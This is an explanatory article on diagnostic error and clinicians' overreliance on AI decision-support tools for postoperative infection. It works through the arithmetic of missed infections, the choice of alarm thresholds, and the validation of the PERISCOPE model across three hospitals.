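# Diagnostic error and overreliance in AI clinical decision support: the case of postoperative infection

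## Postoperative infection and the software that classifies it

A postoperative infection is any infection that follows an operation, whether in the wound, the space where the surgeon worked, the lungs or the urinary tract. Hospitals use software to estimate which surgical patients will develop one, look for signs of one in records and wound photographs, and count the ones that occurred. Software that gives a clinician a risk estimate, a diagnosis or a recommendation about a particular patient is called clinical decision support. Some of these programs add up a few risk factors, while others use machine learning to derive their own rules from the records of past patients. Both kinds will sometimes label an infected patient low risk, and a clinician who accepts the label may treat the infection late.

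An invented case shows how that could happen. A surgeon removes part of a woman's bowel and joins the two ends. Four days later her pulse is fast, and her C-reactive protein (CRP, a blood marker of inflammation) has climbed overnight from 130 to 170 milligrams per litre. The decision-support tool in her record shows "low risk". The surgeon has a long ward round to finish and decides to wait. Two days later a scan shows an abscess (a pocket of pus) next to the join, and a radiologist drains it.

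### What the infections are and when they appear

Infections of the wound, urinary tract and lungs are the most frequent complications of surgery, according to van der Meijden, van Boekel and colleagues (2024) in *Automated Identification of Postoperative Infections to Allow Prediction and Surveillance*. They report that between 6.5% and 25% of patients develop an infection within 30 days, depending on the study.

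The invented patient has a surgical site infection (SSI), an infection of the incision or of the organ or space operated on. American hospitals that report to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) classify these infections by depth, using the rules in CDC's *Surgical Site Infection Event (SSI)* (2026). A superficial infection involves only the skin and the tissue just beneath it, a deep one reaches the muscle and its lining, and an organ/space infection lies deeper still, as her abscess does. Hospitals watch for deep and organ/space infections for 30 days after colon surgery and for 90 days after a knee replacement.

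Bowel surgery carries a high risk of infection because the bowel is full of bacteria. Jahangir, Haghdoost and colleagues (2024), in *Incidence and Risk Factors of Surgical Site Infection in Abdominal Surgeries*, pooled 81 cohorts and found about 10.6 surgical site infections per 100 abdominal operations, and 13.65 per 100 for bowel surgery alone. Rates varied so widely between cohorts that the average is a poor guide to any single hospital. The complication bowel surgeons fear most is an anastomotic leak, in which the join (the anastomosis) fails and bowel contents escape into the abdomen. *Clinical Burden of Anastomotic Leak After Elective Colorectal Cancer Surgery* reports leaks in 5.8% of 943 patients.

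These infections take days to become apparent. Noaman, Shoaib and colleagues (2026), in *The post-discharge anastomotic leak clock*, cite a meta-analysis of 25 studies in which the median time to diagnosis of a leak was 6.9 days. Gessler, Eriksson and Angenete (2017), in *Diagnosis, treatment, and consequences of anastomotic leakage in colorectal surgery*, found a mean of 8.8 days and a range of 2 to 42 days among 60 leaks. A diagnosis on day six is therefore unremarkable, which is one reason a delay like the invented patient's would be hard to spot in hospital statistics. Wound infections tend to appear later. McLean, Sgrò and colleagues, in *Multimodal machine learning to predict surgical site infection*, studied two groups of abdominal surgery patients in which clinicians diagnosed wound infections after means of 9.3 and 11.3 days.

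By then many patients are at home. How many depends heavily on the operation and the hospital:

| Operations | Share of SSIs found after discharge | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Caesarean, three Ethiopian hospitals | 63% | *Predictors of surgical site infections following cesarean delivery in public hospitals* |
| Various, two Italian data sets | 39% and 60% | *Early recognition of methicillin-resistant Staphylococcus aureus surgical site infections* |
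| Colon and rectal cancer resection | 24% and 21% | *Multicenter surveillance study of surgical site infection and its risk factors* |

Length of stay probably explains part of the variation, since a patient who stays longer has more time to fall ill on the ward. When hospitals discharge patients early, the patient is often the only person who can notice the first signs of infection.

### Why early diagnosis is hard

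Surgery by itself produces most of the signs of infection. Damaged tissue releases inflammatory molecules that cause fever. Nohra, Appelbaum and colleagues (2024) note in their guidance, *Fever and infections in surgical intensive care*, that up to 39% of postoperative patients have at least one episode of fever. Fever in the first 48 hours usually has a cause other than infection and tends to settle within days, according to *Early postoperative fever as a predictor of pancreatic fistula after pancreaticoduodenectomy*.

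*Postoperative fever after liver resection* covers 797 patients. Infections developed in 21.9% of those with fever and 7.1% of those without. Fever is therefore some evidence of infection, but nearly four in five feverish patients had no infection, and 28 of the 116 infected patients had no fever. Nohra and colleagues warn that old age can blunt the fever response. Common painkillers can also suppress it.

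Healing and infected incisions are both red, warm, swollen and sore. Fluid in the abdomen is also a poor guide to infection. *Usefulness of CT scan as part of an institutional protocol* describes 44 patients whom surgeons sent for computed tomography (CT) on suspicion of a leak after rectal surgery. Scans showed free fluid in 5 of the 24 patients who had a leak and 9 of the 20 who did not. The difference may be due to chance, but it does not support treating fluid as a warning sign. Contrast dye escaping from the bowel was a far better sign, since all 18 patients whose scans showed it had a leak.

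Even CT misses many leaks. In *Colorectal anastomotic leak*, Marres, van de Ven and colleagues (2017) reviewed 35 patients with serious leaks who had a CT scan, and in 11 of them the radiologist's report showed no sign of the leak. The median time from scan to intervention was one day when the scan missed the leak and zero days when it found it. The study is small and retrospective, and one group may have included more patients who were sicker or harder to diagnose. Still, the missed leaks closely resemble the invented case, in which software rather than a scan gave false reassurance and treatment came later.

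Blood tests help most when a surgeon follows them over several days. Noaman and colleagues give approximate CRP cut-offs of 159, 114 and 109 milligrams per litre on days three, four and five, below which a leak becomes less likely. The invented patient's CRP was below the cut-off on day three (130) and well above it on day four (170). CRP is better at ruling out a leak than at confirming one, so a high value does not establish that she has a leak. Under the pathway they propose, though, a surgeon would examine her, order further blood tests and consider a CT scan if she had a persistently fast pulse or an abnormal CRP trend. Their paper is an editorial, and the pathway has not yet been tested in a prospective trial.

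### Forecasting, detecting and counting

A tool that classifies patients as infected or uninfected, or as high or low risk, can produce four kinds of result. Flagging an infected patient is a true positive, and failing to flag one is a false negative, or missed infection. Flagging an uninfected patient is a false positive, or false alarm, and not flagging one is a true negative. The invented patient's case is a missed infection. How much that matters and whether the software was at fault depend on what it was being used for.

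Forecasting tools estimate, around the time of surgery, a patient's chance of developing an infection over the following weeks. Examples include the American College of Surgeons' surgical risk calculator, which appears in 33 of the 116 prediction studies that van der Meijden and colleagues reviewed, and PERISCOPE, a newer model. A single infection does not show that a forecast was wrong. If a model gives 100 patients a 5% risk, about five of them should become infected, and the model has failed only if the number is far from that, such as twelve.

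Forecasts can also become outdated. Suppose the "low risk" on the invented patient's screen was calculated when she left the operating theatre, so it does not reflect her pulse or CRP on day four. It may have been a fair estimate at the time, but a surgeon who reads it as a description of her current condition is making a mistake that the model's accuracy figures would not reveal.

Detection tools classify the patient's current state. McLean and colleagues studied patients who sent in wound photographs and answers about symptoms during the 30 days after abdominal surgery. Their neural network (a machine-learning model made of many layers of simple calculations) estimates the probability that clinicians will confirm a surgical site infection within 48 hours. In a simulation, they used it to screen out every response with a predicted probability of 20% or less, so that staff would review only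 the rest. A false alarm takes a few minutes of a clinician's time, but if the network screens out a patient who has an infection, no clinician sees the photograph and so nobody can overrule the software.

Surveillance tools find infections in records so that a hospital can count them, usually after the event. If a tool missed the hypothetical patient's abscess, her care would not change, because the radiologist has already drained it, but the hospital's infection rate would be too low. Even a perfect count would not reveal the delay, because the abscess counts as one organ/space infection whether it is drained on day four or day six.

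The definitions used to count infections also differ from those doctors use to diagnose them. Under the CDC rules, a diagnosis of cellulitis (a spreading skin infection) around the incision does not by itself qualify as a superficial SSI, though a doctor would treat it. A falling count can also reflect missed infections. *Interpreting Abdominal Surgical-Site Infection Trends Across the COVID-19 Shock* points out that when recorded superficial infections fall while organ/space infections hold steady or rise, the hospital may have become worse at finding the superficial ones.

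Errors in counting infections affect later patients indirectly, because developers use records of who had an infection as labels to train and test their models. These records are often poor. Van der Meijden and colleagues cite under-reporting of 38% to 77% in complication registries, compared with manual chart review. A model trained on such a registry learns to class some infected patients as uninfected. If its developers then test it on the same registry, those misclassifications are counted as correct.

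### From a wrong output to a late diagnosis

A diagnostic error is a diagnosis that clinicians miss, reach late or get wrong. The invented patient's diagnosis was late. Her surgeon's error and the tool's error can each happen without the other. If the surgeon had ordered a scan on day four despite the label, and it had shown the abscess, the diagnosis would have been on time even though the tool was wrong. Surgeons also made late diagnoses of leaks long before they had any such software.

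Both errors involve deference, which means letting the tool's output settle the decision. Deference is often sensible because a good tool is usually right. It becomes overreliance when the available evidence should have led the clinician to reject the output. The surgeon in the invented case had such evidence in the patient's pulse and CRP. Noaman and colleagues have this situation in mind when they write that algorithms should support decisions rather than serve as "sources of reassurance".

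Automation bias is the tendency to favour automated advice over contrary evidence. Holm, Stanton and Bartlett (2021), in *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, quote an earlier definition that divides the resulting mistakes into two kinds. An omission error is a failure to act because the software gave no prompt. The hypothetical surgeon makes one by not ordering a scan on day four because no alarm has sounded. A commission error is following wrong advice. The surgeon would have made one if the software had recommended discharge and the surgeon had sent the patient home with the abscess forming. The two can be hard to distinguish, because "low risk" can be read as the absence of an alarm or as advice to leave the patient alone, depending perhaps on the wording on the screen.

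Even a careful doctor can rely too heavily on an AI system. Holm and colleagues imagine a junior doctor in a busy emergency department who consults one about a patient with chest pain. She has good reason to believe that it outperforms the average cardiologist. It gives a 76% likelihood of one condition, 13% of a second and 11% for all others together. The patient has one of these other conditions, and the treatment she chooses is dangerous for people who have it. They suggest that overruling the system would have felt like overruling a senior colleague on the telephone. They list heavy workload, complex tasks, time pressure and trust in the system as factors that make automation bias more likely, and all of these can be present on a surgical ward round.

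### What different kinds of study can establish

A single case like the invented one could not prove automation bias, even if it were real, because the surgeon might have waited anyway. To show that the label caused the delay, we would need to know what the same surgeon, or a similar one, would have done without it. No documented case known as of October 2026 traces the whole sequence in a real patient with a postoperative infection, so the evidence has to come from studies of the separate steps.

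Validation studies run a model on patients whose outcomes are already known, and some compare its estimates with those of surgeons. They can show how often a tool misses an infection, but not what a clinician would have done with its output. To study that, researchers run experiments in which they give clinicians written cases or images, make some of the software's advice wrong on purpose, and compare the decisions with those of clinicians who had no advice or correct advice. This is the cleanest way to measure how much clinicians defer to the software, and some experiments also test whether explanations, warnings or training reduce that deference. However, the setting is artificial because the participants know that no patient will come to harm. Few of these experiments concern surgical infection.

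Studies of tools in daily hospital use can establish whether patients' care or outcomes changed after a hospital adopted a tool, though other things usually changed in the same months. Surveys and interviews record how much surgeons say they trust such tools, but surgeons may act differently when treating patients. Studies of delay compare length of hospital stay, costs and deaths between patients whom surgeons treated early and those they treated late. Most of these studies don't involve software, so they can estimate the effects of a delay without showing what caused it.

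## The arithmetic of a missed infection and of deference

Suppose 1,000 patients have an operation and 100 of them develop an infection. At the end of each operation, a decision-support tool either flags the patient as high risk or labels them low risk. It flags 75 of the 100 infected patients, so its sensitivity (the share of infected patients flagged) is 75%. Its specificity (the share of uninfected patients not flagged) is also 75%, so it leaves 675 of the other 900 unflagged and raises 225 false alarms.

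| | Infected | Not infected | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 75 | 225 | 300 |
| Not flagged | 25 | 675 | 700 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

A surgeon looking at a label doesn't know whether the patient is infected, so the useful figures are the proportions within each row of the table. Of the 300 flagged patients, 75 have an infection, so the positive predictive value (PPV) is 25%. Of the 700 unflagged patients, 675 have no infection, so the negative predictive value (NPV) is 96.4%.

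The NPV of 96.4% is less reassuring than it sounds, because 900 of the 1,000 patients have no infection and labelling every patient "low risk" would give an NPV of 90%. A patient the tool does not flag has a 3.6% risk of infection, compared with 10% across all patients. That difference is useful, but the group the tool calls low risk still includes a quarter of all the infected patients.

Both predictive values depend on the base rate, the share of patients who become infected. The 10% used here is realistic. In *Leveraging AI-based prediction in perioperative and critical care*, van der Meijden (2025) found infections within 30 days of 9.4% of 253,010 operations at three hospitals. In the most recent two years, the rate was 14% and 15% at the two academic hospitals and 4% at the third, which did more orthopaedic surgery. If the hypothetical tool kept its sensitivity and specificity at a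 hospital with a 4% rate, its NPV would rise to 98.6% and its PPV would fall to 11%. At 14%, the figures would be 94.9% and 33%. The higher NPV makes the tool look more reassuring where infections are rarer, but it would still miss one infection in four at either rate.

### Updating "low risk" when a new sign appears

The woman in the earlier example had a "low risk" label, and on day four she had a fast pulse and a rising CRP. Suppose these two signs appear together in 40% of infected patients and 5% of uninfected ones. The combination is then eight times as common in infected patients as in uninfected ones, which is a likelihood ratio of 8.

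Of the 25 infected patients whom the tool did not flag, 10 will have the sign, as will about 34 of the 675 uninfected ones. She is therefore one of about 44 patients with the sign, 10 of whom have an infection, so her risk is about 23%.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer in one step, provided that the risks are written as odds:

odds after the sign = odds before the sign × likelihood ratio

Her odds before the sign were 25 to 675, or 1 to 27. Multiplying by 8 gives 8 to 27, which is a probability of 8/35, or 23%. The same sign would put a flagged patient at 73%, and a patient at a hospital without the tool at 47%. The label is therefore still informative on day four, and a surgeon who ignored it would overestimate her risk. But her chance of infection has risen from 1 in 28 to nearly 1 in 4 without any change to the label on the screen.

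Real signs vary a lot in strength. In *C-Reactive Protein as a Negative Predictive Marker for Anastomotic Leakage*, a high CRP five days after oesophageal surgery had a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 82% for a leak, giving a likelihood ratio of about 4. The change in CRP was a much stronger sign in *Trend of C-Reactive protein after colorectal surgery may increase predictive value*, with a ratio of about 26, although that figure rests on only 13 leaks. Because leaks were rare, only 12 of the 23 patients above the cut-off had one. For an unflagged patient with a 3.6% risk, a ratio of 4 would raise the risk to 13% and a ratio of 26 to 49%.

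The multiplication is valid only if the sign is as informative among unflagged patients as among patients in general. This is most plausible when the tool could not have used the sign. PERISCOPE, for instance, issues its forecast within an hour of the end of surgery and does not revise it, so a blood test on day four is new evidence. If a tool's score already includes that blood test, multiplying by its likelihood ratio counts the test twice. The infections the tool misses may also be the ones with the faintest signs, in which case the true ratio among unflagged patients is below 8.

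Clinicians seem to find this hard. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) describes work by Agarwal and colleagues in which radiologists ignored the overlap between what they had seen themselves and what the AI predicted. The radiologists also gave the AI's predictions too little weight, which is the opposite of overreliance.

### Choosing the threshold

Many tools produce a percentage, and somebody has to decide how high it must be before a flag appears. Suppose that the hypothetical tool flags patients at a predicted risk of 10% or more. Here is what two other thresholds might do with the same 1,000 patients:

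| Threshold | Missed infections | False alarms | PPV | NPV |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 10 | 450 | 17% | 97.8% |
| 10% | 25 | 225 | 25% | 96.4% |
| 20% | 50 | 90 | 36% | 94.2% |

Lowering the threshold from 10% to 5% finds 15 more infections but causes 225 more false alarms, or 15 for each extra infection found. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what happens to a flagged patient. Finding one abscess early may justify 15 extra blood tests but would not justify 15 extra operations.

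*A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) explains how to turn this judgement into a number. Suppose a surgeon would order a scan only if a patient's risk of infection is at least 10%. A 10% risk is odds of 1 to 9, so the surgeon is treating a missed infection as nine times as bad as an unnecessary scan. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) points out that, by the same reasoning, a 5% threshold accepts up to 19 false positives for each true positive, and a 40% threshold accepts up to three false positives for every two true positives.

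Thresholds can therefore imply value judgements that nobody meant to make. McLean and colleagues, for example, used a 20% cut-off to screen out patients' responses. If the predicted probabilities were calibrated (in line with observed infection rates), the cut-off implies that a missed wound infection is only four times as bad as an unnecessary look at a photograph, a ratio that seems far too low.

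Another common approach is to pick the threshold that maximises sensitivity plus specificity, which in the table is 10%. Van Calster and colleagues object that this treats the two as equally important, which they almost never are in medicine, and implicitly sets the threshold at the base rate. Van der Meijden used each hospital's own infection rate as the cut-off when reporting PERISCOPE's sensitivity and specificity. If that cut-off were used to decide treatment, a missed infection would count as much as about 6 false alarms at the two academic hospitals and about 22 at the third, though an infection is presumably no worse for the patient there. The thesis does not propose using it this way. It assesses clinical usefulness over thresholds from 0 to 30% and says that the right threshold may differ between specialties and even between patients.

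Once there is a threshold, net benefit combines the infections found and the false alarms in one figure. For *n* patients and a threshold probability *p*:

net benefit = true positives/*n* − (false positives/*n*) × *p*/(1 − *p*)

At the 10% threshold the last term is 1/9, so the tool's net benefit is 75/1,000 − (225/1,000 × 1/9) = 0.075 − 0.025 = 0.05. This is as good as finding 50 infections per 1,000 patients with no false alarms. It is better than scanning nobody, which has a net benefit of zero by definition, and better than scanning everybody, which also comes to zero here because the 900 unnecessary scans, weighted by 1/9, cancel the 100 infections found.

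This works only if the predicted risks are calibrated. Vickers and colleagues imagine dividing all of a model's predictions by ten. The AUROC (the probability that the model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random one without it) would not change, because the patients would stay in the same order. But a patient with a 40% risk would be told 4%. A tool can therefore rank surgical patients very well and still show "low risk" for most of the infected ones.

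### The surgeon and the tool together

So far the surgeon has been missing from the calculation. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, worked out how to include the user when they studied software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. They treated the reader and the software as one system and calculated how often the system as a whole misses a cancer. Written in terms of infections caught instead of cancers missed, their equation is:

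team sensitivity = *s* × *a*1 + (1 − *s*) × *a*0

Here *s* is the tool's sensitivity, *a*1 is the chance that the surgeon acts on an infected patient whom the tool flags, and *a*0 is the chance that the surgeon acts on an infected patient whom it does not flag. "Acts" means orders the scan or starts the treatment when the signs first appear.

Suppose a surgeon working without the tool catches 70 of the 100 infections, including half of the 25 that the tool would miss. With the tool, the surgeon acts on 95% of the infected patients it flags and 20% of those it doesn't. The fractions below are averages over many groups of 1,000 patients.

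| Infected patients | Number | Caught without the tool | Caught with the tool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 75 | 57.5 | 71.25 |
| Not flagged | 25 | 12.5 | 5 |
| All | 100 | 70 | 76.25 |

The team catches about 76 infections, six more than the surgeon alone, so the tool helps on average. But missed infections among the unflagged patients rise from 12.5 to 20, which a hospital comparing only the totals would not see. Seven or eight patients whom the surgeon alone would have treated promptly now wait, and the woman with the abscess could be one of them.

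Strigini and colleagues call the difference between *a*1 and *a*0 an "importance index", because it shows how much the outcome depends on the tool. Here it is 0.75, so for every 100 additional infections the tool flags, the team catches 75 more on average. Even with a perfect tool, the team would catch only 95 out of 100 infections unless the surgeon's response to flags also improved.

This difference does not measure deference, because a gap exists even without the tool. The unaided surgeon in the example catches 77% of the infections that the tool would flag and 50% of the others, since infections that are hard for software to spot tend to be hard for people too. The evidence of deference is the fall from 50% to 20% among unflagged infections, which only a comparison with unaided surgeons can reveal.

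Not all of that fall is overreliance. An unflagged patient really is at lower risk, so a surgeon should want stronger evidence before acting. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) formalizes this with signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling signal from noise. When there is no alarm, the user should work from the probability of a signal given no alarm, which is lower than the overall probability.

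In the running example, a surgeon with a 10% threshold should act once the odds of infection reach 1 to 9. An unflagged patient starts at 1 to 27, so the surgeon needs a sign with a likelihood ratio of at least 3. A sign with a ratio of 2 would raise the risk to 18% at a hospital without the tool, which would justify a scan, but to only 7% in an unflagged patient, which would not. As a result, some infected patients will wait even though the surgeon has made no mistake. Overreliance begins when the surgeon dismisses signs with a ratio above 3, as the woman's surgeon did with a ratio of 8.

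### When deference loses more infections than it gains

A less sensitive tool produces fewer correct flags and more false reassurance, so at some point the team does worse than the surgeon alone. To find that point, let *b*1 and *b*0 be the unaided surgeon's chances of acting on the same two groups of infected patients, here 0.77 and 0.50. Per infected patient, the team gains *s* × (*a*1 − *b*1) from the flags and loses (1 − *s*) × (*b*0 − *a*0) from the missing ones. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives:

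break-even *s* = (*b*0 − *a*0) / [(*b*0 − *a*0) + (*a*1 − *b*1)] = 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.18) ≈ 0.62

With these rates, deference costs more infections than it saves once the tool's sensitivity drops below about 62%.

That calculation holds the unaided surgeon's two chances fixed while *s* falls, so the total number of infections the surgeon would catch unaided also falls. This would fit a move to a hospital where infections are harder for everyone to recognise. If instead the tool deteriorates on the same patients, perhaps because a laboratory feed stops working, the unaided surgeon still catches 70 of 100 and the break-even rises to 67%. Greater deference also raises the break-even. If the surgeon acted on only 5% of unflagged infections, the original formula would give 71%, leaving little margin below the tool's actual 75%.

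The result is just as sensitive to the gain from correct flags. If flags did not help the surgeon at all (*a*1 = *b*1), any tool that missed a single infection could only do harm. This may be realistic. In a mammography study by Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, readers who used detection software caught fewer of the cancers it had left unmarked than readers without it did, and no more of the cancers it had marked correctly. The researchers did not assign readers to the two groups at random, which weakens the comparison.

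False alarms also matter, because a surgeon who responds to 95% of correct flags will respond to many wrong ones too. If nine unnecessary scans are acceptable for each infection found, the 6.25 extra infections the team finds justify about 56 extra scans of uninfected patients. The tool raises 225 false alarms. If these lead to more than 56 extra scans, after subtracting any that the low-risk labels prevent, the team has a lower net benefit than the surgeon alone, even though it finds more infections.

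### Which of these numbers could be measured

The formula uses a single *a*0 for every unflagged infection, even though some infections are obvious and others are not. Strigini and colleagues show why this matters with hypothetical easy and difficult mammograms. On the easy ones, readers miss 18% of cancers when the software fails and 14% when it succeeds. On the difficult ones, the rates are 90% and 40%. Nine-tenths of the cancers are easy cases, yet cutting the software's misses on them tenfold lowers the readers' overall miss rate only from 18.9% to 18.7%. The same improvement on the difficult tenth lowers it to 17.1%. For surgery, this suggests that a tool's average sensitivity matters less than its sensitivity to the infections that surgeons tend to overlook.

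The formula also leaves out time. It classes every infection as caught or missed, but a surgeon sees a patient on the ward every day and has further chances to catch the infection. Most of the "missed" infections in the example would be caught late, and the formula does not measure the delay.

A hospital can estimate *s* by running the tool on its own past patients, if it has good records of who had an infection. The four rates for the surgeon have to come from experiments with clinicians. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) used a suitable design, in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images on their own, then again with an AI's help after a two-week gap. Repeating the cases with the same people separates the effect of the advice from differences between clinicians.

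Finding out how those rates change over months of use is much harder. Strigini and colleagues expect that users may grow complacent or become better at noticing the software's failures, and that improving the software could make them less attentive. Surgeons would have few chances to learn from the software's misses. At 25 misses per 1,000 patients, a surgeon who performs 200 operations a year would see about five a year, and might never connect a late diagnosis with the software's label from the previous week.

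## Models that predict infection, tested on hospital records and against surgeons

A hospital can measure a forecasting tool's sensitivity by running it on past patients whose outcomes are known. Van der Meijden, van Boekel and colleagues (2024) did this for the PERISCOPE model in *Development and validation of artificial intelligence models for early detection*. They developed the model at Leiden University Medical Centre in the Netherlands (which they call Hospital A), then tested it at Radboud University Medical Centre, also in the Netherlands (Hospital B), and at a general hospital in Genk, Belgium (Hospital C). The records covered 253,010 operations on 210,247 patients, with 23,903 infections within 30 days.

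PERISCOPE is a commercial product, and its lead researcher is also head of clinical affairs at Healthplus.ai, the Amsterdam company whose servers run it. The team published the code that calculates the performance figures but kept the model proprietary, so other researchers cannot easily repeat the work.

### How the forecast works

The model uses 56 variables from the electronic health record, including the patient's age, other illnesses, medication, blood tests, and the type and length of the operation. It summarises readings such as heart rate separately for the 24 hours before surgery and for the operation itself. It then gives the percentage chance of an infection within 7 days and within 30 days.

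The method, gradient boosting, starts with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions (did the operation last more than two hours?) that ends in an estimate. The first tree makes many errors, so the algorithm builds a second tree to correct some of them, a third to correct what remains, and so on, then adds up the results. This lets the model learn combinations that nobody specified, such as a long operation mattering more in a patient with diabetes.

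The team left out children, pregnant patients, eye surgery, and admissions whose main operation was to treat an infection, so the model makes no predictions for these groups. It also lacks some known risk factors, including smoking, because the hospitals' data did not include them.

### Who counts as infected

To train the model, the researchers had to decide which past patients had an infection. Complication registers miss too many infections, and reading a quarter of a million charts was not feasible. The researchers therefore labelled an operation as followed by infection if the register listed one, if the patient received antibiotics for more than 72 hours (other than preventive courses), or if a surgeon operated to treat an infection.

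Van der Meijden describes a small check of an early version of this label. Two clinicians reviewed 30 operations that the label classed as infected and 30 that it classed as uninfected, and they agreed with it in 54 of the 60 (90%, although the thesis gives 93%). The clinicians worked from prescriptions, procedure data and registrations, which are largely the same data that produce the label, so an infection that left no trace in those data would have been missed by both the clinicians and the label.

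Thirty cases labelled uninfected are also too few to rule out a serious problem. If three of them had really been infected, the error rate would be 10%. At Leiden's infection rate of 13%, 870 of every 1,000 operations would be labelled uninfected, so a 10% error rate would mean 87 missed infections in addition to the 130 labelled ones. The true number may be much lower.

Infections that appear after discharge are a particular worry because the hospital's record may not show antibiotics prescribed by a family doctor. A model trained on that record would then count an infected patient as uninfected, which could make its forecasts too low for patients the hospital is considering sending home.

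The label can also record an infection where there was none. Preventive courses of antibiotics don't count, but four days of treatment for a suspected infection do, even if the suspicion proves wrong. This could become a bigger problem once doctors use the tool. Van der Meijden mentions prescribing antibiotics as one possible response to a high forecast. If a high forecast persuades a doctor to treat a doubtful case for four days, the case will count as an infection and the forecast will look correct, whether or not the patient had one.

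### What happens at another hospital

A model often does worse away from the hospital where it was built, because patients, treatments and record-keeping differ. Researchers call this domain shift. Van der Meijden, van Boekel and colleagues reported an example in *Towards Proactive Surgical Infection Management*. An earlier version of PERISCOPE performed well on Leiden's records and less well on Radboud's, though both are academic hospitals. The two sets of records differed in infection rates and in how doctors treated infections with antibiotics.

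The 2024 study measured the problem and tried to fix it. The researchers first ran the Leiden model unchanged on operations from 2022 and 2023 at the other two hospitals. They then retrained it on each hospital's own older records and tested it again on the same recent operations. These are the results for the 30-day forecast:

| Hospital | AUROC | Calibration slope | Calibration intercept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
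| A (Leiden) | 0.82 | 0.90 | −0.10 |
| B, before local updating | 0.77 | 0.89 | −0.41 |
| B, after local updating | 0.82 | 0.94 | −0.06 |
| C, before local updating | 0.85 | 1.90 | −1.08 |
| C, after local updating | 0.91 | 0.95 | −0.02 |

A perfectly calibrated model has a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. A negative intercept means the predicted risks are too high on average. A slope above 1 means the predictions are too bunched together, and a slope below 1 means they are too spread out.

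Hospital C shows most clearly why AUROC alone is not enough to judge whether a model works at a new hospital. Before updating, the model ranked patients there better than it did in Leiden, with an AUROC of 0.85 against 0.82, but its predicted risks were much too high. The intercept was −1.08, which on the usual definition means that the predicted odds of infection were about three times too high. A group of patients with a 4% infection rate would therefore have had predictions of around 10%.

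That error would have caused more false alarms than missed infections, because the model was developed at a hospital with a 15% infection rate and used at one with a 4% rate. A model moved from a low-rate hospital to a high-rate one would tend to classify too many patients as low risk. The researchers also started with models from Hospital B and Hospital C, and local updating helped about as much.

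The retrained models also relied on different variables. Only one, whether the procedure was high-risk, was consistently important at all three hospitals. Van der Meijden distinguishes between how a disease develops, which should be much the same everywhere, and how a hospital selects, treats and records its patients. A model learns both, but what it learns about one hospital's practices doesn't transfer to another.

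Local updating takes a lot of data and work. The team required more than 10,000 past operations for each updating dataset, and staff have to clean the data and keep monitoring the model. A small hospital might need several years to accumulate that many operations, and the oldest records could be out of date by then.

Results for other models confirm that tests at a new hospital deserve the most weight. *Before Sepsis Strikes*, a 2026 systematic review of 19 studies of infection after abdominal or general surgery, reports that a model from one study of only 525 patients had an AUROC of 0.934 but overestimated risk. GloSSI, a model for gastrointestinal surgery, had a modest AUROC of 0.738 on the 14,019 patients used to develop it, but its AUROC was nearly the same (0.730) when researchers tested it on 8,464 others, and its calibration slope was 1.008.

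These AUROCs are hard to compare with PERISCOPE's. A model that covers all kinds of surgery can raise its AUROC by ranking bowel operations as a higher infection risk than minor orthopaedic ones, which any surgeon could do, whereas a model for gastrointestinal surgery alone has to distinguish between similar patients. Such easy comparisons probably explain part of PERISCOPE's 0.91 at Hospital C, where over a third of the operations were orthopaedic.

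More complex methods don't always predict infection better, either. Piebpien and colleagues, in *Can machine learning models improve the prediction of surgical site infection*, analysed 12,596 abdominal operations, 404 of which were followed by surgical site infections. They revised an old statistical score using six variables, which raised its AUROC from 0.668 to 0.768. Four machine-learning models with 14 variables scored between 0.651 and 0.679. Some of these had overfitted, meaning they had learned quirks of the training data that did not recur in other patients.

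### How many infections PERISCOPE misses

Van der Meijden (2025), in *PERISCOPE*, a set of conference slides, gives the updated model's sensitivity, specificity and NPV at each hospital. Combining these with the infection rates for 2022 and 2023 also gives the PPV and the number of patients in each group:

| Per 1,000 operations | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Infections | 139 | 147 | 38 |
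| Infections flagged | 104 | 100 | 31 |
| Infections missed | 35 | 47 | 7 |
| False alarms | 224 | 171 | 135 |
| Sensitivity | 75% | 68% | 82% |
| Specificity | 74% | 80% | 86% |
| PPV | 32% | 37% | 19% |
| NPV | 95% | 94% | 99% |

Hospital A's results almost match those of the hypothetical tool in the previous section. The three hospitals recorded 5,365 infections over the two years. At these cut-offs, the model would have missed about 1,350 of them, or one in four.

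Those cut-offs, each hospital's own past infection rate, are used only to report results. On a hospital's screens, PERISCOPE shows its two percentages with a traffic light. The slides do not give the cut-offs for the colours, so the share of infected patients who would be shown as green could be higher or lower than one in four.

The researchers also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages the PPV over every level of sensitivity. It ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 across the six final models (a 7-day and a 30-day model for each hospital). A model that guessed at random would score about the same as the infection rate, which ranged from 2.5% to 15% in these data. PERISCOPE is therefore far better than guessing, but many of its flags are false. For a rare outcome, this measure can be more informative than the AUROC, which can be high even when most flagged patients are uninfected.

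### Emergency surgery and existing infections

At Hospital A, the model was much weaker in two groups. Its AUROC was 0.66 for emergency surgery and 0.68 for patients who already had an infection when they had an operation for something else. Using the model had no higher net benefit in either group than treating everybody, or nobody, as high risk. At the other two hospitals, its AUROC was above 0.70 in every group the researchers tested.

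The high infection rate in the two weak groups, between 40% and 43%, explains part of this. Suppose a surgeon orders extra tests for any patient with a risk above 30%. If the average risk is 40%, the surgeon should test everyone unless the model can identify patients whose risk is well below 30%, and a model with an AUROC of 0.66 will do that poorly. A low forecast for an emergency patient in Leiden is therefore a poor reason to be less vigilant.

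Changes in record-keeping may also have contributed. In Leiden's records for 2014 to 2021, 14.6% of operations were labelled "emergency" and 5.2% "as soon as possible". In 2022 and 2023 the shares were 2.9% and 17.3%, while planned surgery stayed at 80%. The hospital had most likely changed how it classified urgent operations. The model would then have been trained on the old classification and tested on the new one, which is a domain shift within a single hospital.

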